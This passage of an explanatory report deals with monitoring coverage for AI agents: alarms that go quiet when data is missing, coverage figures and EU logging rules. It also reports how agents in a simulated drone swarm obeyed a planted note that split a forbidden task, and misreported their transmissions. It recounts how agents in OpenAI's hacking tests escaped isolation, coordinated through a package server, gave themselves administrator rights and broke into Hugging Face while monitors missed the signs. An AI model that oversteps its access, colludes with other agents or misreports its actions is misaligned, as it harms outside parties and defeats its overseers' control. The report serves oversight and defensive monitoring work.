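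The workflow itself has to report the zero. Grafana describes how to make a query return 0 when it finds nothing, for cases where missing data are not a problem. If the shop did this, a failed exporter would show up as zero errors, the best possible value.

Even `breaching` takes time to raise an alarm. In AWS's examples, one healthy reading followed by four missing points leaves the alarm at OK under every setting. Longer periods extend the delay, so a team that counts events hourly might wait most of a working day. In another example, a single high reading with two missing points on each side raises an alarm under `missing` and `breaching`, but gives OK under `notBreaching`. With that setting, a fault that produces one high count and then takes the exporter down can pass unnoticed.

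#### When one group disappears

When a query returns no data, Grafana puts the alert into a separate No Data state and, by default, creates a new alert called `DatasourceNoData`. Grafana's *No Data and Error states* warns that the new alert has different labels from the original, so existing notification rules may not apply to it. The operator can instead choose to treat missing data as an alarm, as normal, or as no change.

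A query often returns several series, such as one error rate for each type of payment card. If one series vanishes while the others continue, Grafana keeps its last state for two evaluations and then sets it to Normal. If an alert was active for that series, Grafana also sends a message that the alert has been resolved. Suppose a rising error rate for one card type triggers an alert, and then the program that handles those cards crashes and stops sending data. The person on call soon receives a message that the alert has been resolved, even though the program is down. A note in the message gives the reason as `MissingSeries`, but this helps only if the shop displays it. Similarly, when a CloudWatch alarm covers several series and one disappears, CloudWatch sets that series to OK, whatever the operator chose for missing data.

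This design makes sense because cloud systems start and stop servers all day to match demand. If every planned shutdown raised an alarm, staff would soon ignore them. But the software can't distinguish a server that someone switched off from one that crashed unless it has a list of what should be running.

### Rules that can never fire

Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, runs each alerting rule as a query and raises an alert if the query returns a result. If the query names a metric that does not exist, it returns nothing, and Prometheus reports no error. Cloudflare's *Monitoring our monitoring* (2022) gives the example of a rule that queries `http_requests_totals` when the metric is named `http_requests_total`. The rule is valid but will never fire, so it looks the same as a correct rule for a healthy service.

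A rule with the correct metric name can still return nothing if its time window is too short. Prometheus needs at least two readings within the window to calculate a rate. If it collects readings once a minute and a rule calculates the rate over the past minute, the window contains only one reading and the query returns nothing, however many errors there are.

Alerting rules that once worked can also stop working. Cloudflare found several times that upgrading a program that supplies metrics had renamed or removed some of them, while the rules still used the old names. Adding a label to a metric can break a rule too. OpenTelemetry documents that version 0.147.0 of the Collector renamed its own metric `rpc.server.duration` to `rpc.server.call.duration`, and that version 0.148.0 removed the metrics for message size. An alarm on message size would have stopped working after that update.

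Ordinary tests miss this because they supply made-up data under the name the author expects. Checks that receive no input, like the 67 in Wu's assistant that ran on empty strings, can have the same weakness.

Cloudflare wrote a tool called pint, which runs the query in every rule against a live Prometheus server. If the query returns nothing, pint looks up each metric and label in the query and reports those that don't exist. It can do this before a new rule is deployed and at regular intervals afterwards, so it also catches metrics and labels that are renamed later.

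The tool can confirm that a metric exists, but not that it still means the same thing. If the shop's developers stopped counting timeouts as errors but kept the metric's name, the rule would still pass the check. A counter for a rare error may not exist until the error first happens, so a correct rule can look broken, and staff may get used to dismissing the warning. When pint runs continuously, it reports problems as metrics that Prometheus has to collect, so if Prometheus fails, both the alerts and pint's warnings about them stop.

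### Heartbeats and alerts on absence

Heartbeats are sent on a schedule, so a missing one can indicate a failure. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* recommends the `breaching` setting for them. In a busy workflow, ordinary traffic can replace the heartbeat. The shop starts a run every nine seconds on average. If requests come independently and at a constant rate, a gap of more than a minute occurs about 12 times a day, but a gap of more than two minutes occurs only once in about 64 days. An alarm after two minutes without a run would therefore rarely be false. At night, with perhaps 20 runs an hour, about half of all gaps would exceed two minutes, so the shop would need a heartbeat.

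As the Azure incident showed, a heartbeat proves only that its sender and its own channel work. OpenTelemetry similarly warns that the Collector can be running while telemetry fails to get through, and that a record can be transferred successfully but be impossible to find afterwards. It recommends checking at the destination and sending the Collector's own measurements by a path that still works if the main one fails. The shop could run a test refund every five minutes and query the monitor's database for all eight spans. That would cover the whole path for an ordinary refund, but not for a type of refund that the test never uses.

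Prometheus can also raise an alert when a metric has been absent for some time. According to Grafana, the simplest version fires only when every series of the metric is gone, so losing a single series, such as one card type, does not trigger it. Writing a separate rule for each group works only while the groups stay the same. A more flexible query finds series that appeared in the past 24 hours but not in the past ten minutes.

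That query has two gaps. It can't detect a program that never sent anything, such as a new agent with a faulty exporter. It also covers only the past 24 hours. If a series stops at 18:00 on Friday, the alert ends at 18:00 on Saturday even though nothing has recovered, so staff who return on Monday find no active alert.

Partial losses are even harder to detect. If the Collector drops one span in ten, heartbeats and most series continue. OpenTelemetry cautions that comparing the number of spans entering and leaving the Collector may not reveal the loss, because filtering, sampling and copying all change the expected ratio and some spans may just be waiting. The shop can instead compare the number of `issue_refund` spans with the number of payments in its bank records, provided that it counts the spans before sampling.

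Numbering events shows where one is missing. If a program numbers its spans and the monitor receives 41, 42 and 44, the monitor can detect that span 43 is missing. If the last span before a silence is lost, no higher number follows to reveal the gap, so numbering works best together with a heartbeat. Neither method detects a step that never produced an event.

### Violated, satisfied or unknown

A monitor that can detect a gap can report its result using a method from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks running systems against exact rules. The monitor evaluates the rule on every complete record that would fit the events it received. It reports "violated" if the rule fails in all of them, "satisfied" if it holds in all of them, and "unknown" if the missing events could change the result.

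Here is how this works for the rule that every refund needs an earlier policy check. The runs have ended, and the agent's program has numbered the tool calls:

| Calls received | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 `lookup_order`, 2 `check_policy`, 3 `issue_refund` | satisfied | Nothing is missing and the check came first |
| 1 `lookup_order`, 2 `issue_refund` | violated | Nothing is missing and there was no check |
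| 1 `lookup_order`, 3 `issue_refund` | unknown | Call 2 may have been the check |
| 1 `lookup_order`, 2 `check_policy`, 4 `issue_refund` | satisfied | Call 3 came after the check, so it cannot break the rule |

The last row keeps the number of unknowns down, because a gap leads to "unknown" only if the missing event could change the result.

The same reasoning applies to a threshold. The shop's hourly alarm fires at 17 runs with errors. Suppose the monitor has counted 12 of these and detected that three runs are missing. The true number is at most 15, so there is no alarm. If six runs are missing, the true number could be as high as 18, so the verdict is "unknown". If the monitor has already counted 17, the alarm is justified whatever the missing runs contain.

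A verdict of "unknown" would be needlessly cautious if the six runs went missing at random, because the chance that at least five of them had errors would be about one in 50 million. The verdict is reasonable if one fault could both cause the errors and destroy the record of them. For a deliberate random sample that leaves out 90% of runs, assuming the worst about the missing runs would almost never give a clear verdict, so a statistical estimate is more useful.

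### False all-clears in a drone swarm

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, July 2026) tests such a monitor in a military simulation of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Three drones and a ground vehicle each use a language model to plan their actions, and their orders forbid them to build a complete profile of a facility without approval. An attacker plants a note in the mission data that tells them to divide the work. One of the four then records coordinates, and the others collect images, communications data and access routes.

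Each of these actions is allowed, and each vehicle stays within its own limit for radio transmissions. But together the vehicles commit three violations: they complete the forbidden profile, they exceed their joint transmission limit, and one drone enters a sensitive zone without authorisation.

Kekatos and colleagues compared three arrangements. In one, each vehicle had only its own monitor. In another, a central "best-effort" monitor combined whatever messages arrived. The last was also central, but it kept track of missing messages and could return "unknown". Each faced the three violations under three conditions, which makes nine cases:

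| Arrangement | No fault | One message lost | One vehicle jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Central, best-effort | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Central, tracks missing messages | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

The profile seemed incomplete because the message reporting the images was lost. Jamming removed another part of the profile along with that vehicle's transmissions, so the joint total also seemed to be within its limit. The best-effort monitor reported no violation in any of the three cases.

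Both central monitors detected six of the nine violations. Tracking missing messages replaced a false all-clear with a report that evidence was lacking, but it did not recover the messages' content. The figure of nine for the separate monitors depends partly on definition, because none of them has a rule about joint behaviour and Kekatos and colleagues count the absence of an alert as an all-clear.

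The third arrangement relies on numbered messages and on a clock at the mission's base that ticks once a second, even when every vehicle is silent. Removing the check for gaps in the numbering brought back the false all-clear after the lost message, and removing the clock brought back the two caused by jamming. Across four kinds of mission, the separate monitors gave 18 false all-clears, the best-effort monitor gave nine and the third arrangement gave none.

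In 500 randomised missions with one essential message missing, the best-effort monitor gave a false all-clear every time and the other monitor never did. These results follow from the design, since a rule that needs four messages cannot fire when only three arrive. Kekatos and colleagues therefore describe their experiments as tests of whether the design keeps its guarantee under faults, not as measurements of accuracy in the field.

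Another of their tests applies to any monitor that reads summaries. They divided the work between two groups of vehicles, each with a coordinator that reported only its own group's data. When a message went missing inside one group, the mission monitor correctly returned "unknown" only if the coordinator marked its summary as incomplete. The shop's hourly error count should therefore come with the number of runs it covers. Twelve errors in 400 runs and 12 errors in the 250 runs whose data arrived are different findings, but a chart of the count alone shows the same point for both.

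With a two-second timeout, the monitor wrongly reported a vehicle as silent about 2.9 times per mission. A five-second timeout reduced this to 0.5 and a ten-second timeout to zero, but with ten seconds, jamming went unnoticed for about nine seconds instead of four.

In this design, missing messages can change an all-clear to "unknown", but a violation stands once the events that prove it have arrived. That is right for a rule such as "no more than one payment per run", because missing events can't undo a second payment. The rule about policy checks needs different treatment, because a lost `check_policy` event could have shown that the run complied. Kekatos and colleagues list their rule against unauthorised entry among those for which a reported violation is always real. This seems mistaken by their own definition, since a lost authorisation would make a permitted entry look like a violation.

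The design also assumes that vehicles may stop reporting but will not send false reports. In an extra experiment, the four vehicles had a joint limit of 900 bytes of transmissions. They sent 1,200 but reported 800. A monitor that relied only on these reports missed the violation, but one that also had an independent radio receiver detected it. When the researchers jammed the receiver, that monitor's verdict became "unknown".

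### When "unknown" becomes routine

The main objection to the third verdict is that people will learn to ignore it. Suppose the shop loses one span in a thousand. A run has eight spans, so about 0.8% of runs, or 77 a day, will have a gap. If someone had to spend five minutes checking each resulting "unknown", the checks would take more than six hours a day, nearly all of it spent on healthy runs. People would be tempted to switch the verdict off. To reduce No Data alerts, Grafana suggests options such as keeping the last state and waiting longer before notifying anyone. It also says that relying only on the last state may not be appropriate where strict monitoring is critical, and suggests extra rules for long interruptions.

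Kekatos and colleagues reply that an "unknown" verdict changes what a commander can do. A commander who knows that a sector cannot currently be certified can hold back or send another vehicle, whereas a false all-clear encourages the action the attacker wants. They also point out that an "unknown" can be provisional, because the monitor revises it when the missing data arrive, but by then an all-clear may already have led to a decision. These are good reasons to have the verdict, but the experiments counted verdicts and did not test how people respond to them. The study's main measure is the share of violations that did not receive a false all-clear, and the third arrangement scored 100%. A monitor that always returned "unknown" would score the same, so the measure is informative only alongside the number of unknowns.

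At the shop, a program could handle most of these verdicts without a person. It could wait ten minutes for late spans, then look for the policy check in the policy service's own log. It could count the cases still unresolved each hour and raise an alarm if the count passed a threshold. If the Collector began dropping 5% of spans, the number of runs with gaps would rise from about three an hour to 135, and a single alarm about the Collector would be more useful than 135 about individual runs.

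The shop could make the verdict block payment of the most expensive 2% of refunds until their records are complete. At the usual rate of lost events, this would delay one or two refunds a day, and it would work even if nobody read the verdict.

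## Telemetry coverage and what it is a share of

Lost spans, sampling and unconnected environments all reduce the share of a workflow that a monitor can score. Coverage expresses that share as a number:

`coverage = observed cases / all cases in a stated population`

Measured telemetry coverage depends heavily on what counts as a case, which can be a run, a step, a payment or an hour, and on the population, which can be one website or a whole company.

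### Six coverages for one agent

The refund agent makes its 9,600 runs a day on the shop's website, and we assume for simplicity that each run ends in one payment. The shop has also installed the agent at its phone desk and on a test system, but neither is connected to the monitor. Each day, 96 of the website runs leave no trace, and another 864 leave a trace without a payment span because the agent pays through a script.

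| Coverage by | Population | Observed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 9,600 website runs in a day | 9,504 | 99% |
| Step | 67,200 steps in those runs | 65,664 | 98% |
| Type of action | 9,600 payments in those runs | 8,640 | 90% |
| Environment | 3 installations of the agent | 1 | 33% |
| Time | 720 hours in a month | 702 | 97.5% |
| Depth | 9,600 runs, counted only if the record includes reasoning, tool inputs and tool results | 480 | 5% |

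The shop could truthfully report any of these as its telemetry coverage, and most people would choose the 99%. But a refund made under the wrong policy rules usually shows up only in the tool results, which the shop records for 480 runs a day. If ten refunds a day go wrong and the shop picks those 480 runs at random, they will include one bad refund every two days on average. The relevant figure for checking whether a policy check came before every payment is 90%.

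The figure for steps is also misleading because it gives a lookup the same weight as a payment, although only the payment can lose money. Payments are one step in seven but make up 960 of the 1,536 missing steps. This matters more as agents take more actions. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files, running code or making transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

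A monitor's ability to detect failures also depends on how much of each run it reads. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs. Two companies that both monitor 100% of runs could therefore have very different chances of catching a failure if only one of them monitors the chain of thought.

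The gaps overlap, so multiplying the six percentages does not give overall coverage. For example, the missing steps and missing payments already include those from the 96 runs without a trace.

### Cases missing from the denominator

The table depends on knowing that there were 9,600 runs. A dashboard that gets all its data from telemetry doesn't have that number. It can divide the complete traces by the traces that arrived, which gives 9,504 out of 9,504, or 100%. If the exporter failed for half the customers, about 4,750 traces would arrive and the dashboard would still show 100%.

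Rates of unsafe behaviour have the same weakness. Techzine's *New AI runtime risks demand large-scale AI runtime telemetry* reports that a product from the vendor Codenotary monitors more than three million agent interactions a day. About 7% of them, or some 210,000, trigger an alert. The 7% describes monitored interactions only, so it can't be applied to everything the customers' agents do. If the product saw 80% of all interactions, the share that deserved an alert by the same standard could be anywhere between

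`0.80 × 7% = 5.6%` and `0.80 × 7% + 20% = 25.6%`

The lower figure assumes that none of the unseen interactions would trigger an alert, and the higher one that all of them would. Neither extreme is likely, but calculating even this range requires a figure for coverage. The 7% is also not a rate of harmful actions, because the alerts include excessive token use and unusual retries.

### Counting from outside the telemetry

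To find what is missing, the shop needs a count from a system that keeps working when its telemetry fails. It has several candidates, each with gaps of its own:

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider's bill | Model calls and tokens for each account | Agents that use another provider or the shop's own computers |
| Network logs | Connections to the model provider and the payment service | What the agent did over each connection |
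| Payment records | Every refund that moved money | Refunds that the agent wrongly refused |
| An inventory of credentials | Every key that can call the payment service, including unused ones | How often each key is used, and whether two agents share it |

Payment records are the most useful here because they cover the action that matters most. One day's statement from the payment provider lists 10,060 refunds. The telemetry for the same day, counted before sampling, contains 8,652 `issue_refund` spans. An employee could reconcile them as follows:

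1. She matches spans to payments by reference number. Of the 8,652 spans, 8,640 match a payment. The other 12 may be false successes, so she looks them up individually.
2. That leaves 1,420 payments without a span. The statement shows which key authorised each payment, and the inventory of credentials shows who owns the key.
3. Staff made 120 of these payments by hand. They are outside the population, which is payments by the agent.
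4. The phone desk's copy of the agent made 340. Its key is in the inventory, but nobody had connected that copy to the monitor.
5. The remaining 960 came from the website. For 864 of them there is a trace that contains `run_script` at the right time, and for 96 there is no trace at all.

The agent therefore made 9,940 payments, and the monitor received a span for 8,640 of them, or 87%. The employee also has a list of causes, each needing a different repair. Dividing the two totals would have given 86%, which is close only by luck, because the denominator would include the staff's payments and the numerator would include the 12 unmatched spans.

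Matching depends on a shared reference number. The payment reference is in the tool's result, which telemetry normally omits, so the developers have to add it to the span as a separate attribute. Even then, matching can be slow. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, notes that the information operators need often exists but is hard to find because it is scattered across tools that use inconsistent names. A payment made just before midnight may appear on the next day's statement, so a small number of unmatched items is normal.

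Comparing the telemetry with the model provider's bill would reveal a different set of gaps. The website and the phone desk together make 39,760 model calls a day, at four per run, but the telemetry contains only 38,016 `chat` spans. The missing 1,744 come from the phone desk and the 96 lost runs. The shop needs both comparisons because this one doesn't detect the 864 payments by script, where the model calls left the usual spans.

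Neither would find an agent that an employee runs on a private account and never handles a payment. The network logs might, if the agent runs on the company's network. An inventory of credentials can show which systems such an agent could reach, but only if people don't share keys.

### Why agreement between signals proves little

The same program emits the shop's metrics, traces and logs, often through the same exporter, so if all three show 9,504 runs, they don't independently confirm that count. If the program crashes before it sends anything, the run is missing from all three. The 864 payments by script are also missing, because the script bypasses the payment tool, which contains the code that writes the span, increments the counter and logs the message.

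A method that ecologists use to count animals makes the problem precise. It is called capture–recapture, and it estimates the size of a population from two incomplete lists:

`estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists`

Suppose a day has 9,600 runs, of which the traces contain 9,120 and the logs contain 8,640. If traces and logs lose runs independently, about 8,208 runs will appear in both. The estimated total is then 9,120 × 8,640 / 8,208 = 9,600, which matches the true total and includes the runs missing from both.

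If one fault instead removes the same runs from both the logs and the traces, every run in the logs is also in the traces, so the overlap is 8,640 and the estimate is 9,120. That estimate omits the 480 runs missing from both. The closer two signals are in origin, the more an estimate based on their overlap understates the number of missing runs.

Comparing the two counts is still worthwhile, because a disagreement proves that something is wrong. If the metric counts 9,600 runs and only 9,120 traces arrive, the loss happened after the program emitted its data, probably in a queue that only the traces pass through. To detect earlier losses, the shop needs the bank's records or another count that doesn't depend on its own code.

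### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misalignment, here meaning behaviour such as evading a restriction to finish a task. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent saw and did in each run, including its tool calls and chain of thought. More serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. This is far more than most organisations record, both in the share of runs covered and in the detail captured for each run.

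The monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from bespoke or local setups, and OpenAI said it was working to close the gap. OpenAI can probably measure the gap because its agents call models on its own servers, which gives it an independent count of the traffic. A customer would have to get that count from a bill.

OpenAI's 99.9% figure is a share of its internal coding traffic, not of all its agents, which are a much larger population. It excludes everything customers do with the company's models and any internal agents that do other kinds of work. It is also unclear whether internal coding traffic includes research workloads, such as evaluations of unreleased models.

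Within the stated population, the missing 0.1% could matter more than its size suggests. It amounts to as many as 10,000 runs in every ten million. If misbehaviour were equally common everywhere, those runs would contain 0.1% of it. If it were a hundred times as common in bespoke setups, they would contain

`(0.001 × 100) / (0.001 × 100 + 0.999) = 9%`

The factor of a hundred is only an illustration, but some difference is plausible because an engineer who builds a private setup may also leave out the standard safeguards.

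The 99.9% figure is also a coverage rate, not a detection rate. OpenAI uses several monitors to check each run, including some older models, partly because a model might miss misbehaviour by a copy of itself. The extra monitors may raise the detection rate, but they don't change coverage.

### Cost, privacy and ownership

Companies often leave gaps in coverage deliberately, and the most obvious reason is cost. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. Storing and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. They advise companies to record less detail, and note that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk.

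Having a model read the records takes even more computing. Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations in real time, initially added 23% to the computing needed. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on the small share the light check flags.

The shop could do the same with its judge. Coverage by run would be 100%, but a failure that passed the light check would never reach the judge. Whoever reports the 100% should say which check it refers to.

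Privacy mostly limits the depth of telemetry, because a customer's letter may mention an illness or a home address, and any stored copy could leak. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to build protections into a shared format for agent records from the start, including rules on who may read the records and how long a company keeps them. In the meantime, the shop could store the order number, the amount and the policy decision for every run, but keep the letters for only a few. For runs without a stored letter, it could still check the amount against the order, but not decide whether the customer had used the item.

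When several teams share responsibility for agents, whole environments tend to go unmonitored. According to Infosecurity Magazine, that responsibility is spread across software engineering, infrastructure, web development and security. The field technology chief of Splunk, which sells monitoring software, says that when a job belongs to everyone, no one does it. At the shop, the developers look after the website's agent, but customer service bought the phone desk's copy, which went unmonitored without anyone deciding that it should.

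Ownership of the data can also be split between companies. The model provider may hold the full reasoning and the payment provider the payment record, while the shop has only the spans. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the companies don't share this data, so even a bank willing to pay for complete records can't get them. The shop would have to negotiate access in its contracts, since more storage would not help.

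### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and monitoring of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the Act is a useful test of whether a law can prescribe telemetry coverage.

Under the logging rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by the system's provider and the organisation that uses it. Traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". *Record-keeping*, a guide to this part of the Act, notes that the rule gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

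Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, has a list of what logs must contain at a minimum. They must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If a search wrongly found no match, the minimum log would contain only the times and the name of the database, which would not be enough to investigate the failure.

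The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers (organisations that use a high-risk system) to monitor the system on the basis of its instructions for use. They must also keep its logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. This applies only to logs "under their control", so a deployer does not have to keep the record of an agent's reasoning if a vendor holds it.

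The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to run a monitoring system after their product is on the market, and to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically", in proportion to the risks. The data may come from deployers or other sources. If only 40 of a provider's 200 customers send data, any rate calculated from it is a share of those 40 customers' activity, and may not hold for the other 160, who may have the least monitoring.

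None of the three articles sets a minimum coverage, detection rate or sampling rate. They use words such as "appropriate", "relevant" and "proportionate" instead. This is reasonable, because a rule requiring 99% coverage would have to specify what the 99% is a share of, and that differs between a recruitment tool and a medical device. But two providers can both claim to comply while keeping records of very different completeness, and outsiders have no common figure for comparing them.

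Much of this does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the duties in Articles 12 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The postponement does not cover Article 72, which is in another chapter. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. Its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear, however. Providers have to use the data to evaluate whether a system complies with requirements that are postponed, and most of the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are postponed too.

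The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council justify the change as giving providers more flexibility. Technical standards may be more precise. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that two standards on AI logging were not yet final. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment.

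## Which signals were seen in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the alerts staff received and what they did about each, so outsiders can see where each signal was lost.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can attack software through a given weakness. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access, but many used Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages, as a message board to exchange attack methods and leaked credentials.

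Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and response, so the history of the alerts comes only from the company.

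### The signals in order

| Date | Signal | Response | Where the gap lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July outage do not know about the board | Escalation |
| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue | Interpretation, then escalation |
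| 5 July | An alert follows an outage of Artifactory | Staff repair and rebuild the service, and evaluations resume on 7 July | Threshold, then interpretation |
| 8–13 July | None, while agents break into Hugging Face | None | Coverage |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected | Interpretation |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual identity calls | Staff begin stopping the runs the same day and find the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Escalation, by some hours |

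The agents posted their first message on 12 May, two weeks before the team noticed the board. OpenAI doesn't describe what the team did with the observation.

A port sweep tries many network connections in turn to find out which services answer. The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June correctly connected the sweep to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. They still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but agents in a hacking test can be expected to probe networks, so the sweep may have looked normal. Behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere is part of the baseline in such a test, which makes it hard to tell when an agent has left the test and started attacking something real.

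The alert came two weeks before the break-in and one day after agents had given themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. What the on-call staff had learned apparently reached no one else. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of the board or its significance on 5 July.

The alert on 5 July came after the agents' traffic had overloaded Artifactory late the previous evening. Of the events in the sequence, this is the closest to a threshold problem, because an alarm for an unavailable service can fire only once the service has failed. Agents had created two administrator accounts within ten minutes on 26 June, and a fixed rule that reported every new administrator account would have raised an alarm over a week before the outage. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so it's impossible to tell whether other measurements came close to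 raising an alarm.

The staff who responded to the outage found an unauthorised account, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weakness they had found. They treated the incident as a break-in to one program. The models still tended to look for such routes, and just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

An earlier, small warning came on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed with an error. OpenAI lists no alert between 5 and 19 July. Blocked attempts are worth monitoring because they can reveal what an agent is trying to do before it succeeds, although some are innocent mistakes.

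Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the break-in with the agents.

The alert of 19 July worked, but it revealed the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. It fired on requests about accounts and access rights that agents made while attacking OpenAI's own systems. That attack did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, and some of it came from a different model. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert would not have fired.

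During their investigation, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies' independent records matched, which linked the attack to OpenAI nine days after secrets were first taken from a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI from the server address alone.

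OpenAI's alarms did not end the attack either. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after the break-in began.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. For the May and June signals, only "failed to act on" is accurate, since people saw both signals and understood at least part of them. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

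### Monitors aimed at coding agents

OpenAI had used its reasoning monitors mainly on internal coding traffic. The 99.9% coverage it reported in March was a share of that traffic, which did not include ExploitGym. Before the incident, OpenAI was also monitoring "many" of its most important training runs, but no reasoning monitor ran on the evaluations in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

The information existed, because OpenAI stored the agents' reasoning and later gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts that contained it. What was missing was a monitor that read them at the time. Even a sample would have helped. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If a monitor had been reading a random 10% of runs, the chance that it was reading at least one of those 53 would have been

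`1 − 0.9⁵³ = 99.6%`

Sampling 1% of runs would have given a 41% chance of catching at least one affected run, rising to near certainty as the number of agents on the board approached 1,200. This was about two days before Hugging Face lost its first secrets. Sampling suits this kind of incident because one problem spread through hundreds of runs, and a monitor needed to catch only one of them. It works poorly when five runs a day fail independently.

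OpenAI could also have concentrated on the riskiest runs. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that reasoned more were also more likely to find and join the board. A company that could monitor only a fraction of its runs would therefore do well to start with long runs on unsolved tasks, although this pattern is much easier to see afterwards.

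It is less clear why nobody stopped the behaviour in training, where the first message board appeared in May. OpenAI doesn't say whether its monitors covered those runs. If they did, the monitors or the people reading their alerts missed something, and wider coverage alone would not solve the problem.

### A steady total with more serious cases

After the incident, OpenAI searched one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply as training went on.

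A monitor that counted all cases together would probably have missed this. Suppose it finds 100 cases in every 10,000 runs, only one of them serious, and later still finds 100, but with ten serious. A three-sigma chart of the total has an upper limit of about 130 and shows no change. A chart of serious cases alone has a mean of 1 and an upper limit of 4, so ten cases raise an alarm. The total hides the change, as it did with the shop's card types, but here the monitor has to read what the agents wrote to sort cases by severity.

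Complex forms of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common during training, and both trends were visible without sorting. A chart of either might have raised an alarm. However, OpenAI measured all these rates in retrospect, with a monitor it had improved for the purpose. The monitor it had in May might have found fewer cases and shown a different trend.

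### Would the present monitor have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The dates make this plausible. A Hugging Face server first returned secrets at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have had to arrive by early morning on 10 July. By then, agents had been using the main board for more than 24 hours.

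The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, in reasoning that is easy for a monitor to recognise. One agent that refused to join described the activity in its reasoning as "clearly infrastructure hacking". Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged they were acting outside their task and rarely thought about hiding anything from people.

OpenAI reports that its monitors are "very effective" at flagging the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. The main weakness of this claim is hindsight, because OpenAI used the findings of its investigation to make its monitor better at catching those same kinds of behaviour. If the present monitor includes those improvements, the result is little guide to how well it would detect the next incident. OpenAI has not published a test on fresh runs like the one Dubey did of his checks.

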